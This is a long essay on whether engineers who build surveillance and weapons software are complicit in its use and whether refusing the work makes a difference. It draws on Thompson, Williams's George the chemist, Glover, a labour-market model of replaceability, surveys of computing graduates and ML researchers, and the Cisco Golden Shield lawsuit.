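# Engineers' responsibility for surveillance and weapons software, and whether refusing to build it changes anything

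## The two questions, and the ideas needed to answer them

Engineers write the software that states use to watch people, get around encryption and pick targets for weapons. Many of these engineers are civilians at private companies or universities, far from the people the software is used on. Philosophers, lawyers and professional bodies have argued for decades about how responsible the engineers are for that use. Some engineers have refused such work on moral grounds, while others consider it permissible or even a duty.

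An imaginary engineer works for a company that sells facial-recognition software. Her manager asks her to adapt it so that a national police force can match faces in footage of street protests with the photographs on identity cards. The police intend to identify and arrest peaceful demonstrators. She does the work, the system runs, and the arrests follow.

The first question is whether she shares the blame for the arrests, and the second is whether they would have happened if she had refused. People often answer one question with a claim about the other. They defend themselves against blame by saying "Someone else would have built it", which is a claim about what refusing would have achieved. "I want no part in this" is a claim about blame, and it gives no reason to think that refusing will protect anybody. The variations on her situation in the table show that either answer to one question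 can go with either answer to the other.

| | Her refusal would have stopped the system | Her refusal would have changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **She shares the blame** | She knows the purpose, and nobody else can make the software work with the police cameras. | She knows the purpose, and a colleague at the next desk would have finished the job by the same date. |
| **She does not share the blame** | Only she can do the work, but her manager has persuaded her, with convincing documents, that the police want to find missing children. | Her manager has told her the same convincing lie, and the colleague would have done the work. |

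The rows of the table differ in what she knows, and the columns differ in who else is available. Complicity means sharing the blame for someone else's wrong by knowingly contributing to it. Her contribution is what her work adds to the means the police use to commit the wrong, and it is the same size whether or not a colleague was ready to take over. The counterfactual effect of her work is the difference between what happens if she does it and what would happen if she did not. In the top right cell, her contribution is large but her work has no counterfactual effect.

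Some would dispute that this cell can have anyone in it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson explains in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that the standard test treats a person as a cause of an outcome only if it would not have happened without that person's act. On a strict reading, an engineer with a ready replacement causes nothing and so shares no blame, which means that deciding whether her refusal would change anything also decides whether she is responsible. Thompson rejects the strict reading because it would leave the police with a working system for which nobody is responsible. If a colleague's availability excuses the engineer, the engineer's availability excuses the colleague, and the same applies to everyone else in the office. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. This seems the right fix for judging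 blame, but it does not settle whether an engineer who is still deciding should care about blame at all or only about results. The replaceability argument and its best-known test case, George the chemist, concern that question.

Blame requires more than causing harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts also require that the person could have known the likely consequences and was free to act otherwise. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, so the engineer in the bottom row is excused only if she had no good reason to doubt her manager's story. He is also wary of officials who say they had no choice, since they usually mean that they disliked the alternatives. Fear of losing a job may reduce an engineer's blame, but on this view it does not make the work involuntary.

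The question of effect is harder to answer in practice, because nobody can observe what would have happened if she had refused. It also has more than two possible answers, and the columns of the table show only the ends of the range. Her refusal might delay the system by a month, raise its price, leave the police with a worse tool that picks out the wrong people, or encourage three colleagues to refuse as well.

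### Many hands

Dozens or hundreds of people would contribute to a real police system. Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that because so many officials contribute to the modern state's decisions in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. This is called the problem of many hands. Blaming only individuals risks punishing people who could not have prevented the outcome, but if we blame only the organisation, every member is equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each of them did.

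Thompson thinks that investigators give up too early on holding individuals responsible. Whether they can do so depends largely on how they describe the outcome. Perhaps no single engineer caused "mass surveillance", but a particular team may well have decided to leave out the log that would have recorded each search. He admits that even careful investigation leaves some responsibility unassigned, because the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults. To cover this, he proposes naming overseers in advance, with the knowledge and independence to correct the organisation's structure, so that people know whom to blame if the oversight fails.

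Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of technology, brought the problem to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates the four levels at which she found it. No one person in a company makes all the decisions about a product. Separate groups write its modules, often on top of outsiders' code. The finished program depends on other programs, and all of them run on hardware whose faults can be hard to tell from faults in the code. Machine learning involves still more people. One group frames the task and gathers the data, another trains many versions and keeps the one that scores best, and a third monitors the system in use. Any of them may start from a model that another company has already trained, itself the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing a harm through all this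 as a technical challenge that people can meet.

Much of this literature grew out of accidents. A standard example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Nobody wanted the overdoses, and investigators had to work out what had gone wrong. Surveillance and weapons software, by contrast, can do harm by working exactly as the customer ordered. There may be no fault to find, and the difficulty is in dividing blame among people who each did a small piece of competent work, some knowing its purpose and some not.

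### How far the work lies from the use

A tool built to order is the closest to its use. The state writes a specification, and the engineers who fulfil it can usually tell the purpose from it. An existing product that a supplier adapts for a particular customer, as in the facial-recognition example, is one step further away. General services such as rented cloud computing or an AI model are further still. A company may sell the same service to a hospital and an army, and the engineers who maintain it may not know who the customers are. Published research is the furthest away, with no customer and no limit on who can read it.

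The further engineers are from the final use of their work, the more of that work is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military or policing uses. Philosophers have tried to say how much this distance matters. Reagle's *Digital complicity* (2018) applies to technology a framework that Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin developed for the dilemmas of aid workers. A researcher who improves a face-matching algorithm contributes to what an oppressive regime later does with it, but she is blameless if she had no reason to expect that use. Reagle classes consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that the regime can track innocent people as joint wrongdoers rather than accessories.

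Distance, then, reduces blame largely by reducing what an engineer can know, so an engineer who learns how the work is used loses much of that protection. Distance does not reliably predict how much difference an engineer's refusal would make. The installer is very close to the harm but may be easy to replace, while the distant researcher may have had an idea that nobody else would have had for years. Distance does not reliably predict control over later use either. A cloud company can cut off a customer, but a researcher cannot withdraw a published method from the people who have read it.

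Published research can contribute to surveillance even when it seems remote from it. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined computer vision, the branch of computing that interprets images. They linked more than 19,000 papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, dated 1990 to 2020, to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, the number of papers cited in surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. The United States and China produced by far the most papers cited in surveillance-related patents. Among institutions, Microsoft produced the most, ahead of Carnegie Mellon University and MIT, as Trinity College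 Dublin reported.

The team also noticed that papers often call people "objects", which makes it harder for readers to see what the methods are for. Birhane suggested that researchers could exercise a right to conscientious objection and protest collectively against surveillance projects.

A patent shows that somebody saw a use for an idea and wanted legal protection for it, not that a police force ever bought the result. "Data about humans" also includes many uses that few people would object to, such as a car's detection of pedestrians. And a citation does not establish that the patent would have failed without the paper. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether the research made a difference, but much better evidence about what researchers can foresee. Given its findings, a computer-vision specialist would struggle to claim that surveillance is a rare or surprising use of the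 field's work.

### Are tools neutral?

Many engineers would say that a tool is neutral and that only its user can do right or wrong. In their favor, people regularly use technology in ways its designers never imagined, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, design shapes what people do without determining it. Nissenbaum similarly compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet plays a part in the death but has no intentions.

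The people who made the tool may still be at fault, because the bullet's lack of intentions doesn't settle what its manufacturer intended or knew. Software's design also usually reflects somebody's purposes. In the Encyclopedia's example, managers or clients who want to keep certain material from users ask developers to build a content-moderation tool, which then filters according to their ideas of what users should see. Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, goes further and holds that software has never been neutral.

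A more useful test is how much someone would have to change the tool before it served an innocent purpose. A general-purpose database needs no change. But if the facial-recognition engineer adds a screen that ranks citizens by how many demonstrations they have attended, it is hard to think of an innocent use for that screen. Neutrality is therefore a matter of degree, and the neutrality defence is strongest for general services and basic research. Even there, it fails if the supplier knows that a particular customer is about to use the work to do harm, much as it would fail for a shopkeeper who sells a hammer to a man who has said he will hit someone with it.

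### What the professional codes ask

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading society of computing professionals, revised its code of ethics in 2018. The code asks members to promote human rights, respect privacy, report signs of risk and challenge rules they judge unethical (ACM, 2018). Its section headed "Avoid harm" permits intentional harm if those responsible ensure that it is "ethically justified", and requires them to minimise all harm. A footnote in the annotated draft released for comment explains that the clause on intentional harm was meant to make clear that the code does not prohibit work in the defence industry (ACM, 2017).

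Becker, a researcher at the University of Toronto, objected that the clause lets engineers approve their own harmful projects. Scientists must persuade an outside review board before they run risky experiments on people, but the code requires no such outside judgment. It also doesn't require the good a system does to be in proportion to the harm. Under the draft, engineers had to minimise only unintended harm. Becker pointed out that this would have favoured a hydrogen bomb over a weapon that only disables electronics. ACM extended the duty to all harm in the final version but did not answer his other two objections.

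ACM's *Case Study* on automated weapons shows how the society applies its principles. Q Industries, a fictional contractor, starts with bomb-disposal robots and crowd-monitoring drones. It adds facial recognition, then automatic tear gas, and finally agrees to develop lethal responses for several governments. Some of its engineers resign and prepare to speak out, and Q sues them for breach of confidentiality. ACM concludes that the engineers were right to warn the public, even if it meant breaking their confidentiality agreements, but that the lawsuit was also justified and they must accept the consequences. ACM judges the engineers' responsibility without addressing whether their resignations stopped Q.

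Members of the IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, promise to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public "paramount" and to protect the privacy of others. An engineer at a missile company could fairly ask whether "the public" includes people in the country the missile is aimed at. Fichtelberg (2006) found that the engineering societies' codes of that time did not address the ethics of defence research. The codes of two large American contractors, Lockheed Martin and SAIC, covered honest business practice but not what customers did with the products. ACM has since gone further by requiring that intentional harm be justified, but it offers no standard for deciding when a particular war or surveillance programme meets that requirement.

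### No complicity without a wrong

Fichtelberg proposes borrowing the standard from just war theory, the tradition that asks when a state may go to war and how it may fight. An engineer should consider whether the buyer wages war only as a last resort and for legitimate ends, and whether the weapon allows soldiers to spare civilians and keep the damage proportionate. He calls the engineer's responsibility "second order", comparing it to that of an accessory to a crime. He does not hold an engineer who designs a normal weapon responsible if someone uses it against civilians.

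However, a person can be complicit only in a wrong, just as an accessory must be an accessory to a crime. Lepora and Goodin build this into their account by multiplying the badness of the act by the size of a person's contribution and by that person's responsibility for it. If the act was not bad, the engineer deserves no blame for the contribution, however large it was and however well the engineer understood it.

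Someone who thinks a war is just or a surveillance programme is necessary will therefore reject the charge of complicity at the first step. Suppose the police in the example were looking for a group that had set fire to an occupied building. A supporter of the search could grant that the engineer knew the purpose and that her work was essential, and say she deserves credit for it. On this view, refusal needs a defence, and it is worse the more effect it has. Arguments about replaceability or many hands cannot persuade such a person, because the disagreement is about whether the police acted wrongly.

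A supporter with doubts can make the weaker claim that the programme does some wrong, but less than its absence would allow. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to the lesser evil may be the right choice, but they insist that the contributor should still recognise it as an evil. Supporters can make this claim about many actual programmes, since the same database may help the police find both a murderer and a dissident. Thompson's advice to describe outcomes precisely applies here too, so anyone who accuses the engineer has to say which use of the system was wrong, and whether she knew or should have known about that use.

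## George the chemist and the argument that someone else will do the job

An engineer may agree that a weapon or a surveillance system is wrong and still take the job of building it, reasoning that someone else would otherwise do it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams published the best-known test of this defence in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. It was part of his attack on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that leads to the most well-being overall.

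*Against Utilitarianism*, an abridgement that the University of Notre Dame offers students, tells the story of a chemist named George. He has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work. Poor health rules out many jobs. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory's work will continue whatever George does. He says that if George refuses, the post will certainly go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster. The older man is helping George partly because this other chemist alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

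Williams thinks a utilitarian has to tell George to take the job, and has to find the answer obvious, because George's family will be better off and the weapons will probably be developed more slowly. Many people feel that this can't be right, but it is hard to say where the reasoning fails.

### The argument in steps

1. If George refuses the job, someone else will take it.
2. That person will do at least as much harm in the job as George would.
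3. George's taking the job will have no other bad effects that his refusal would have avoided.
4. So the outcome will be no worse if he takes the job than if he refuses it.
5. Taking the job is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
6. So it is not wrong for George to take the job.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny one of the premises (lines 1, 2, 3 and 5). The older chemist claims more than the argument needs. He believes that the rival would do *more* harm than George, and he can add that the salary would help George's family, so he concludes that George ought to take the job.

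The argument that someone else will do the job is not specific to weapons, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it at length in his essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He observed that somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer or as a torturer for the South African police. Most of us would not take the excuse seriously from a torturer. Yet Glover thought the argument very difficult to refute, especially for people who believe, as he largely did, that consequences decide what is right.

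### Arms dealers

Glover's other example was British arms sales to South Africa, which people defended with the same argument. The claim that another country will sell rifles to a brutal government if Britain doesn't is often plausible, since many countries make rifles. It is less plausible for a radar system that only two or three firms can supply. If one of them refuses, the buyer may have to wait, pay more, or settle for something worse.

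Thompson's objection to excusing people because others would replace them also applies to rifle dealers, but it is about blame. The defence that someone else will do the job can still be true as a claim about effects. If five dealers could each fill the order, it may be that nothing would change if one withdrew, even though a great deal would change if all five did.

MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, defends a limited version of the argument. He asks whether a graduate who wants to do good might take a lucrative job in a harmful industry and give away much of the salary. He argues that "morally controversial" careers, which include working for an arms company, are often the better choice for a would-be philanthropist. He excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as hit man or concentration camp guard, partly because of their results. A morally sensitive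 person could hardly bring himself to do such work, and it would give philanthropy a bad name. But he also holds that there are strong reasons against these jobs that don't depend on results, and he needs those reasons because a hit man may be as replaceable as an engineer.

MacAskill argues that taking a controversial job need not wrong anybody. He imagines an engineer, Sophie, who joins a petrochemical company. Carbon dioxide slightly harms everyone in the world, but if the person hired in her place would have caused the same emissions, nobody is worse off because she took the job. If she causes fewer emissions, everyone gains.

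Weapons software fits this pattern less well. Two engineers who write a program for selecting targets will make different mistakes, and different people may die as a result. Suppose a careful engineer's version kills fewer people than her careless rival's would have. Some of the people it kills might still have lived if the rival had got the job, so she can't say that she made everyone better off. She can say that she saved lives overall, but she would be trading some people's lives for others', which MacAskill's example avoids.

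He later gave more cautious advice. In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (2017), he argues that pursuing a career that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if the benefits seem greater than the harm.

Some defenders of the arms trade don't need the argument that someone else will do the job. *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, a philosophical defence of the weapons industry, grants that profit looks like a suspicious motive for making lethal weapons, but argues that the industry sometimes plays a morally valuable role. Someone who believes this about a particular sale would be foolish to add that a rival would have made it anyway, because that would only reduce the credit the seller deserves.

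### What else follows from taking the job

Glover accepts that results matter most but disputes the premise that taking the job has no further bad effects. He first considers what the scientist would otherwise do. If the scientist takes the weapons post, the rival moves to some other project, which may or may not be useful. If the scientist refuses, he can look for a useful project, and he is more likely to choose well because he cares whether his work is useful.

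If George refuses on principle, he may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among scientists who respect him. If he takes the job, the disappointed candidates will complain only about the shortage of posts, which won't discredit the research. Refusing also leaves him free to campaign against it. If he campaigned from inside the laboratory, most people would think him a hypocrite, however subtle his reasons for working there.

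Williams had considered effects on other people two years earlier and thought they would make no difference to the case, because George is not a public figure and other chemists have probably made up their minds. Glover partly agrees. He says a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, might have mattered enormously, but most people attract much less attention. Both men were guessing how much one scientist's decision influences another's, which surely varies between laboratories.

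However, small effects can reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. People sell a currency because others are selling it, and a small party that wins a few more votes looks more electable and so wins more still. Refusals could work in the same way. But nobody can predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will move, so a scientist can count only on a chance of starting one.

He admits that the balance of side effects could favour taking the job for a scientist with little influence, a large family to support and almost no prospect of other work. George fits this description almost exactly.

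He also rejects the popular shortcut of asking "What if everyone did that?" If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But the philosopher David Lyons had pointed out that utilitarians who ask this question must include everything that affects the act's results when they describe it. They must therefore ask what would happen if every qualified scientist took such a job *when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it*. Nothing would change, so the question does not answer the argument that someone else will do the job.

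### Taking the job in order to do it slowly

The older chemist hopes that George will be less keen than his rival. An engineer could go further and take a job intending to work slowly. Glover imagines a scientist who works as slowly as he can without being sacked, and is sceptical of this plan. A consistent utilitarian can justify an occasional lie, but this man must lie every day for years, and people are bad at confining dishonesty to one part of their lives. He may also come to feel a disgust with himself that no argument removes, and Glover thinks people need some self-respect to go on acting morally at all.

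In practice, George also can't work too slowly, or the laboratory will replace him, perhaps with the rival he wanted to keep out. So the delay he can cause is at most the difference between the rival's pace and the slowest pace his employer will tolerate.

Some engineers have accepted work they objected to and deliberately failed to do it well. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) draws on accounts from 115 people who work on software, and interviews with 21 of them, about ethical concerns they had faced at work. One, whose employer wanted a way past spam filters, deliberately built a poor one. Another only pretended to finish the task. A third had turned down a contract on moral grounds and regretted it, because the company hired someone else. That experience led him to the older chemist's conclusion, and he felt it would have been more ethical to take the contract and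 do a bad job.

Doing the work more scrupulously differs from doing it slowly. One researcher in the study worried that his project on facial identification, which finds out who is in a picture, would lead to bias and surveillance. He persuaded his managers to switch to verification, which checks whether two pictures show the same person, partly by telling them the team was too small for the harder task. He changed what the team made without having to keep up a pretence for years.

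Other attempts to add safeguards failed. An engineer whose boss wanted to track employees' locations proposed switching the tracking off whenever they left the work site. The manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the idea as too much work. Safeguards proposed by engineers inside a company thus depend on an employer who will accept them and a customer who won't later have them removed. Palantir's software raises the same problem on a larger scale.

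Suppose George takes the job and slows the research by a year. He contributes to the weapons by doing some of the research, but the counterfactual effect of his work is to delay them. He can defend that effect without having a defence of his contribution.

### Williams's reply: integrity

Williams attacks the premise that taking the job is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse. He argues that if only outcomes count, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He calls this negative responsibility. It would make George answerable for his rival's research if he turned the job down, since he could have kept the rival out by taking it.

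His second example is a harder test of the idea. Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to let the others go if Jim shoots one villager himself. If Jim declines, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams allows that Jim may in some sense be responsible for the deaths if he declines, but argues that Jim will not have made them happen. Describing Jim as acting on the world *through* Pedro leaves out Pedro's own intentions.

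The deeper objection concerns integrity, by which Williams means the connection between people's actions and the commitments around which they have built their lives. In a utilitarian calculation, George's opposition to chemical weapons is one source of satisfaction among everybody's, and the others can outweigh it. Williams finds it absurd to ask a man to set aside his deepest convictions because a stranger's ambitions have changed the total. That would turn him into "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the best available result.

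For Williams, George's integrity has to matter for some reason other than the pain of losing it. If taking the job is right, a utilitarian must regard George's guilt as irrational and has good reason to give it no weight. Williams supports this with a case in which a majority is distressed by the mere sight of a harmless minority. If distress counts whatever its source, the utilitarian calculation may favour removing the minority. A utilitarian can avoid that result by ignoring distress that rests on views irrational by utilitarian standards, but must then ignore George's guilt too.

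Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, but says that in George's case it is "not hard to see" that the utilitarian answer is wrong. He gives no rule that separates the two cases, though he asks whether it matters that the villagers are actual people in front of Jim, while the victims of George's laboratory are hypothetical or far away. If it does, some engineers are closer to Jim's position than to George's. An engineer who knows that her replacement will ship a targeting program with a fault that endangers a particular town can no longer think of the victims as hypothetical.

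Another weakness of the appeal to integrity is that it protects whatever commitments a person happens to have. The zealous rival may have built his life around weapons research, and an engineer whose deepest loyalty is to her country's defence could cite Williams as a reason to build. Someone who finds surveillance only mildly distasteful gets little help from Williams, because mild distaste is not a commitment.

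Glover answered Williams in 1975. He called the attitude behind many refusals the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's Nobel lecture, in which Solzhenitsyn said that the lie might come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover objected that people who follow this principle avoid taking part in wrongdoing themselves, but others will probably suffer as a result.

He also doubts that people lose their integrity when they set a moral feeling aside. Someone may feel revulsion at animal experiments, consider what the experiments contribute to medicine, and decide that the first reaction was excessive. That person has changed their mind without losing their integrity. We also can't always tell a moral feeling from a leftover habit, such as the guilt of an atheist who stays in bed on Sunday morning. The principle also relies on the disputed idea that doing harm is worse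 than deliberately allowing the same harm.

Glover thinks so many of us side with the person who refuses because we confuse judging acts with judging people. We rightly admire the honesty and the horror of killing that lead someone to refuse, since those traits usually do good, but that doesn't make every act they lead to right. If Jim said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, we would see a fine trait that had too strong a hold on him, but we would think much less of him if he cited an article by Bernard Williams and said he must preserve his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives.

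That is a good joke and a fair criticism in Jim's case, where the lives at stake are certain. It applies less well to George, because the harm his refusal would do to others depends on guesses about how zealous a rival would be and what faster research would lead to. He would not obviously do better by giving up a firm conviction for such guesses than by keeping it.

### The labour-market arithmetic

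George has the advantage of knowing for certain what will happen if he refuses. Engineers have to estimate it, and a simple model from labour economics can help. Employers hire fewer people for a kind of work when its wage goes up, and more people are willing to do it. The demand elasticity, *d*, is the percentage by which employers cut hiring when the wage rises by 1%. The supply elasticity, *s*, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows. If one worker withdraws, the number of people employed in the work falls by

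d / (s + d).

In a field with 1,000 workers, where *d* is 0.5 and *s* is 2, when one worker leaves, the wage rises by 0.04% to close the gap. This attracts 0.08% more workers, or 0.8 of a person, and leads employers to manage with 0.02% fewer, or 0.2 of a person. Employment therefore falls by a fifth of a worker, which in practice means that about one withdrawal in five leaves the field one worker smaller.

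If the skill is scarce and *s* is only 0.3, a higher wage brings in few newcomers, and employment falls by 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63 of a worker. The table adds two other values of *d*. All of these elasticities are illustrative, not measured in any real market for weapons or surveillance work.

| | Plentiful skill (*s* = 2) | Scarce skill (*s* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer barely responds to cost (*d* = 0.1)** | 0.05 | 0.25 |
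| **Moderate response (*d* = 0.5)** | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| **Strong response (*d* = 1)** | 0.33 | 0.77 |

Replacement is complete only if employers will pay anything to fill the post, so that *d* is zero, or if the supply of willing workers is unlimited. George's laboratory meets the first condition. A government that badly wants a system may come close to meeting it, which strengthens the replaceability argument in the cases where people most want to reject it. If neither condition holds, refusal makes some difference, though it may be small.

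The model treats all workers as equally good, and they aren't. MacAskill gives the example of a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. Her replacement would save nine, so her presence adds only one. The same reasoning applies to harm. With *d* at 0.5 and *s* at 2, a departing engineer's replacements do 0.8 of a worker's worth of work. If they are 10% less productive than she was, they do only 0.72, and her refusal removes 0.28. George has the opposite worry, that his replacement would be more productive than he is. On the same figures, his refusal would speed up the research only if the replacement were more than 25% more productive. With the scarce skill, the replacement would have to be more than two and a half times as productive. The older chemist may be right to fear the zealous rival, but he would need to know a good deal about the rival to be sure.

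The formula also leaves out delay, because it compares the market before the withdrawal with the market after it has settled. An employer may spend months finding and training someone, which may not matter for a database that will run for twenty years but may matter very much for a system that an army wants before an offensive. The model also omits any influence on colleagues, and it deals with one withdrawal at a time, whereas a project may stop outright once enough people refuse.

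Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, criticises what he calls the Simple Analysis, which compares a worker only with the person who would replace her. That person leaves a vacancy in another job, somebody else fills it, and so on down a chain. Todd calls this the Iteration Effect. If the engineer who takes the surveillance job was previously writing hospital software, the full effect of the first engineer's refusal includes any effect on the hospital.

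Engineers on big projects sometimes add that a fifth of one worker among a thousand is too little to matter. Glover has a much better answer to this separate excuse. In his example, a hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred villagers are eating lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, he has clearly done harm. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit tells himself that he has hurt nobody, even though together they have taken all the food. Glover concludes that where harm comes in degrees, each person should count his share of it, here one lunch out of a hundred, rather than zero. He calls this the principle of divisibility, and he doesn't apply it to all-or-nothing outcomes such as elections. For software, then, it fits a face-matching system that gets slightly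 more accurate with every engineer's work better than it fits a program that either launches or doesn't.

People who disagree about harmful industries are often measuring different things. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre cites a Wall Street veteran named Allen, who thought that the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to give away more than they had ever made to undo the damage. *The replaceability effect*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, treats comparing an industry's total harm with its workers' donations as only a small part of the issue, because other people would fill the same jobs. Allen's figure and 80,000 Hours' could both be correct for the same banker, since the first counts the banker's contribution to the harm and the second counts only how much changes because that banker, rather than someone else, took the job.

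### How many would take it

How easily an employer can replace an engineer depends partly on how many qualified people object to the work. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, May 2026) gives some idea of how common such objections are among new graduates. The survey covered 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all from institutions that teach some ethics in the degree. Most of its figures are for the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, 61 of them Canadian.

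The survey was designed to gently expose inconsistencies between respondents' concerns and their job applications. It first asked where they had applied and what they looked for in a job, and only then how they felt about five possible uses of their labour, including military work and invasions of privacy. If respondents had applied to a company with a record of something they had voiced concern about, the survey showed them examples and asked for their thoughts.

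On average, respondents ranked pay first among six considerations when choosing a job, at 2.31, and ethical concerns last, at 5.01, behind location and workplace culture. About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. On military use of their work, 48% had no concern and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. Among men, 58% had no concern, compared with 30% of other respondents. Some were keen, and one wrote that it would be an honour to serve the country in this way. The older chemist's prediction that somebody else will take the job looks likely to hold for ordinary programming work.

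Respondents also guessed that only 17% of others in the field shared the concern about military use. If the 30% figure is right, students overestimate how many people would be willing to replace them. But, as the researchers acknowledge, people who answer unpaid surveys tend to be more socially engaged than those who don't, so the 17% guess may be closer to the true figure for the field.

Many of them gave the replaceability argument in their own words. One said that if they didn't work for the company, it would hire someone from India for very little money and put out "infinitely worse stuff". The remark is contemptuous, but it also undermines the excuse, because a replacement who does worse work is not a full replacement. Whether worse work means less harm depends on the product, since it might make a censorship tool block less but make a targeting tool kill the wrong people.

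Of those who had voiced a concern and applied to a company with a matching record, 55% said that the examples made them less likely to apply. This is only a prediction of what they would do. The applications they had already sent are actual behaviour, but they are weak evidence of a willingness to build weapons, since most jobs at Amazon or Microsoft have nothing to do with weapons. Several respondents made this distinction themselves. One would not let a company's cloud services for the military rule out an application, but would consider them before accepting a job.

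*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an older survey of people with much scarcer skills. In September and October 2019, 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences responded, 17% of those contacted. Of these, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% work on military logistics. Zhang and colleagues then asked opponents of each application what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Among opponents of autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the work themselves, 42% that they would resign or threaten to (31% of everyone surveyed), and fewer than 1% that they would do nothing.

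If 31% of the leading specialists walked out, employers would struggle to replace them. But "resign or threaten to resign" was a single answer, and threatening to resign is much easier than resigning. The respondents were also imagining a decision that most of their employers had not made. Comparing the 2019 and 2026 figures does not show that opposition has collapsed, because published researchers and job-hunting students are different populations who answered different questions.

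Pay makes both surveys harder to interpret. MacAskill reasons from supply and demand, without measuring it, that employers have to pay more for morally controversial jobs because fewer people want them. If he is right, pay rises as more people refuse, and the extra money appeals most to people who care least about what the work is for. One American student told Abdalla and colleagues that applying to a particular company depended on how much it would pay for the student's morals.

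The accounts that Widder and colleagues gathered in 2022 are more useful for learning what people have actually done. But the respondents had been coding for 17 years on average and chose to answer a survey about ethical concerns, so their accounts can't show how common refusal is. They were also describing their own conduct from memory. The largest group, seventeen respondents, had worried about military uses of their work, and eleven had worried about surveillance of workers or citizens.

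Many had acted by turning down job offers, asking for other projects, or resigning when managers dismissed their objections. One worked at a company where nobody had to work on military software. Those who stayed quiet often gave George's reasons, such as having a family to feed. An interviewee pointed out that Indian engineers on American work visas may have to leave the country if they don't find another job quickly, so they take whatever is available. A developer of war-fighting simulations wanted to leave the industry but found that his experience appealed mainly to other companies in it.

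Several who left saw another developer take over and the work resume, as the older chemist would have predicted, but others did not. One interviewee had been building a model to find customers likely to take on debts they couldn't sustain. He was the only person on the project with serious software skills, and he believed the others could never have put the model into use without him. Another, a contractor, heard that his client had cancelled the project after he resigned. He thought his departure had made the consulting firm look incapable of managing it. Neither project was a weapon, and the first engineer was inferring what happened after he left. Both teams were small and depended on one person, so we would expect from the arithmetic that a single refusal could make a difference.

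## Cisco and China's Golden Shield: when supplying a system counts as complicity

In 2011 a group of Falun Gong practitioners sued Cisco Systems, a California maker of networking equipment, in an American federal court. Falun Gong is a religious movement that began in China in the early 1990s. The Chinese Communist Party turned against it in 1999 and set out to make its followers renounce their beliefs. The plaintiffs said that the police had found them through a surveillance network called the Golden Shield and had then detained and tortured them. They accused Cisco of helping to design the network for the police, knowing what the police would do with it, but didn't accuse anyone at the company of torture. Such a claim is called aiding and abetting, which means helping another person commit a wrong, and it requires a certain level of help and a certain state of mind.

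The plaintiffs never got a trial, because in June 2026, after fifteen years, the Supreme Court ruled that the law gave them no right to sue Cisco for aiding and abetting. Before that, an appeals court had worked out in detail what would make a technology company complicit in torture.

### What the practitioners alleged

*Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, sets out the allegations at length. At this stage of a lawsuit, judges assume the plaintiffs are telling the truth and ask whether the law would then give them a claim, so what follows is the plaintiffs' account.

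The Chinese Communist Party wanted the addresses, purchases, contacts and family details of everyone who practised Falun Gong online, and nobody in China could yet build a system to collect them. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, met President Jiang Zemin several times from 1998 to discuss the project. In 2001 the Chinese police chose Cisco to submit the high-level design for a national network, and the company later won contracts for many of its parts.

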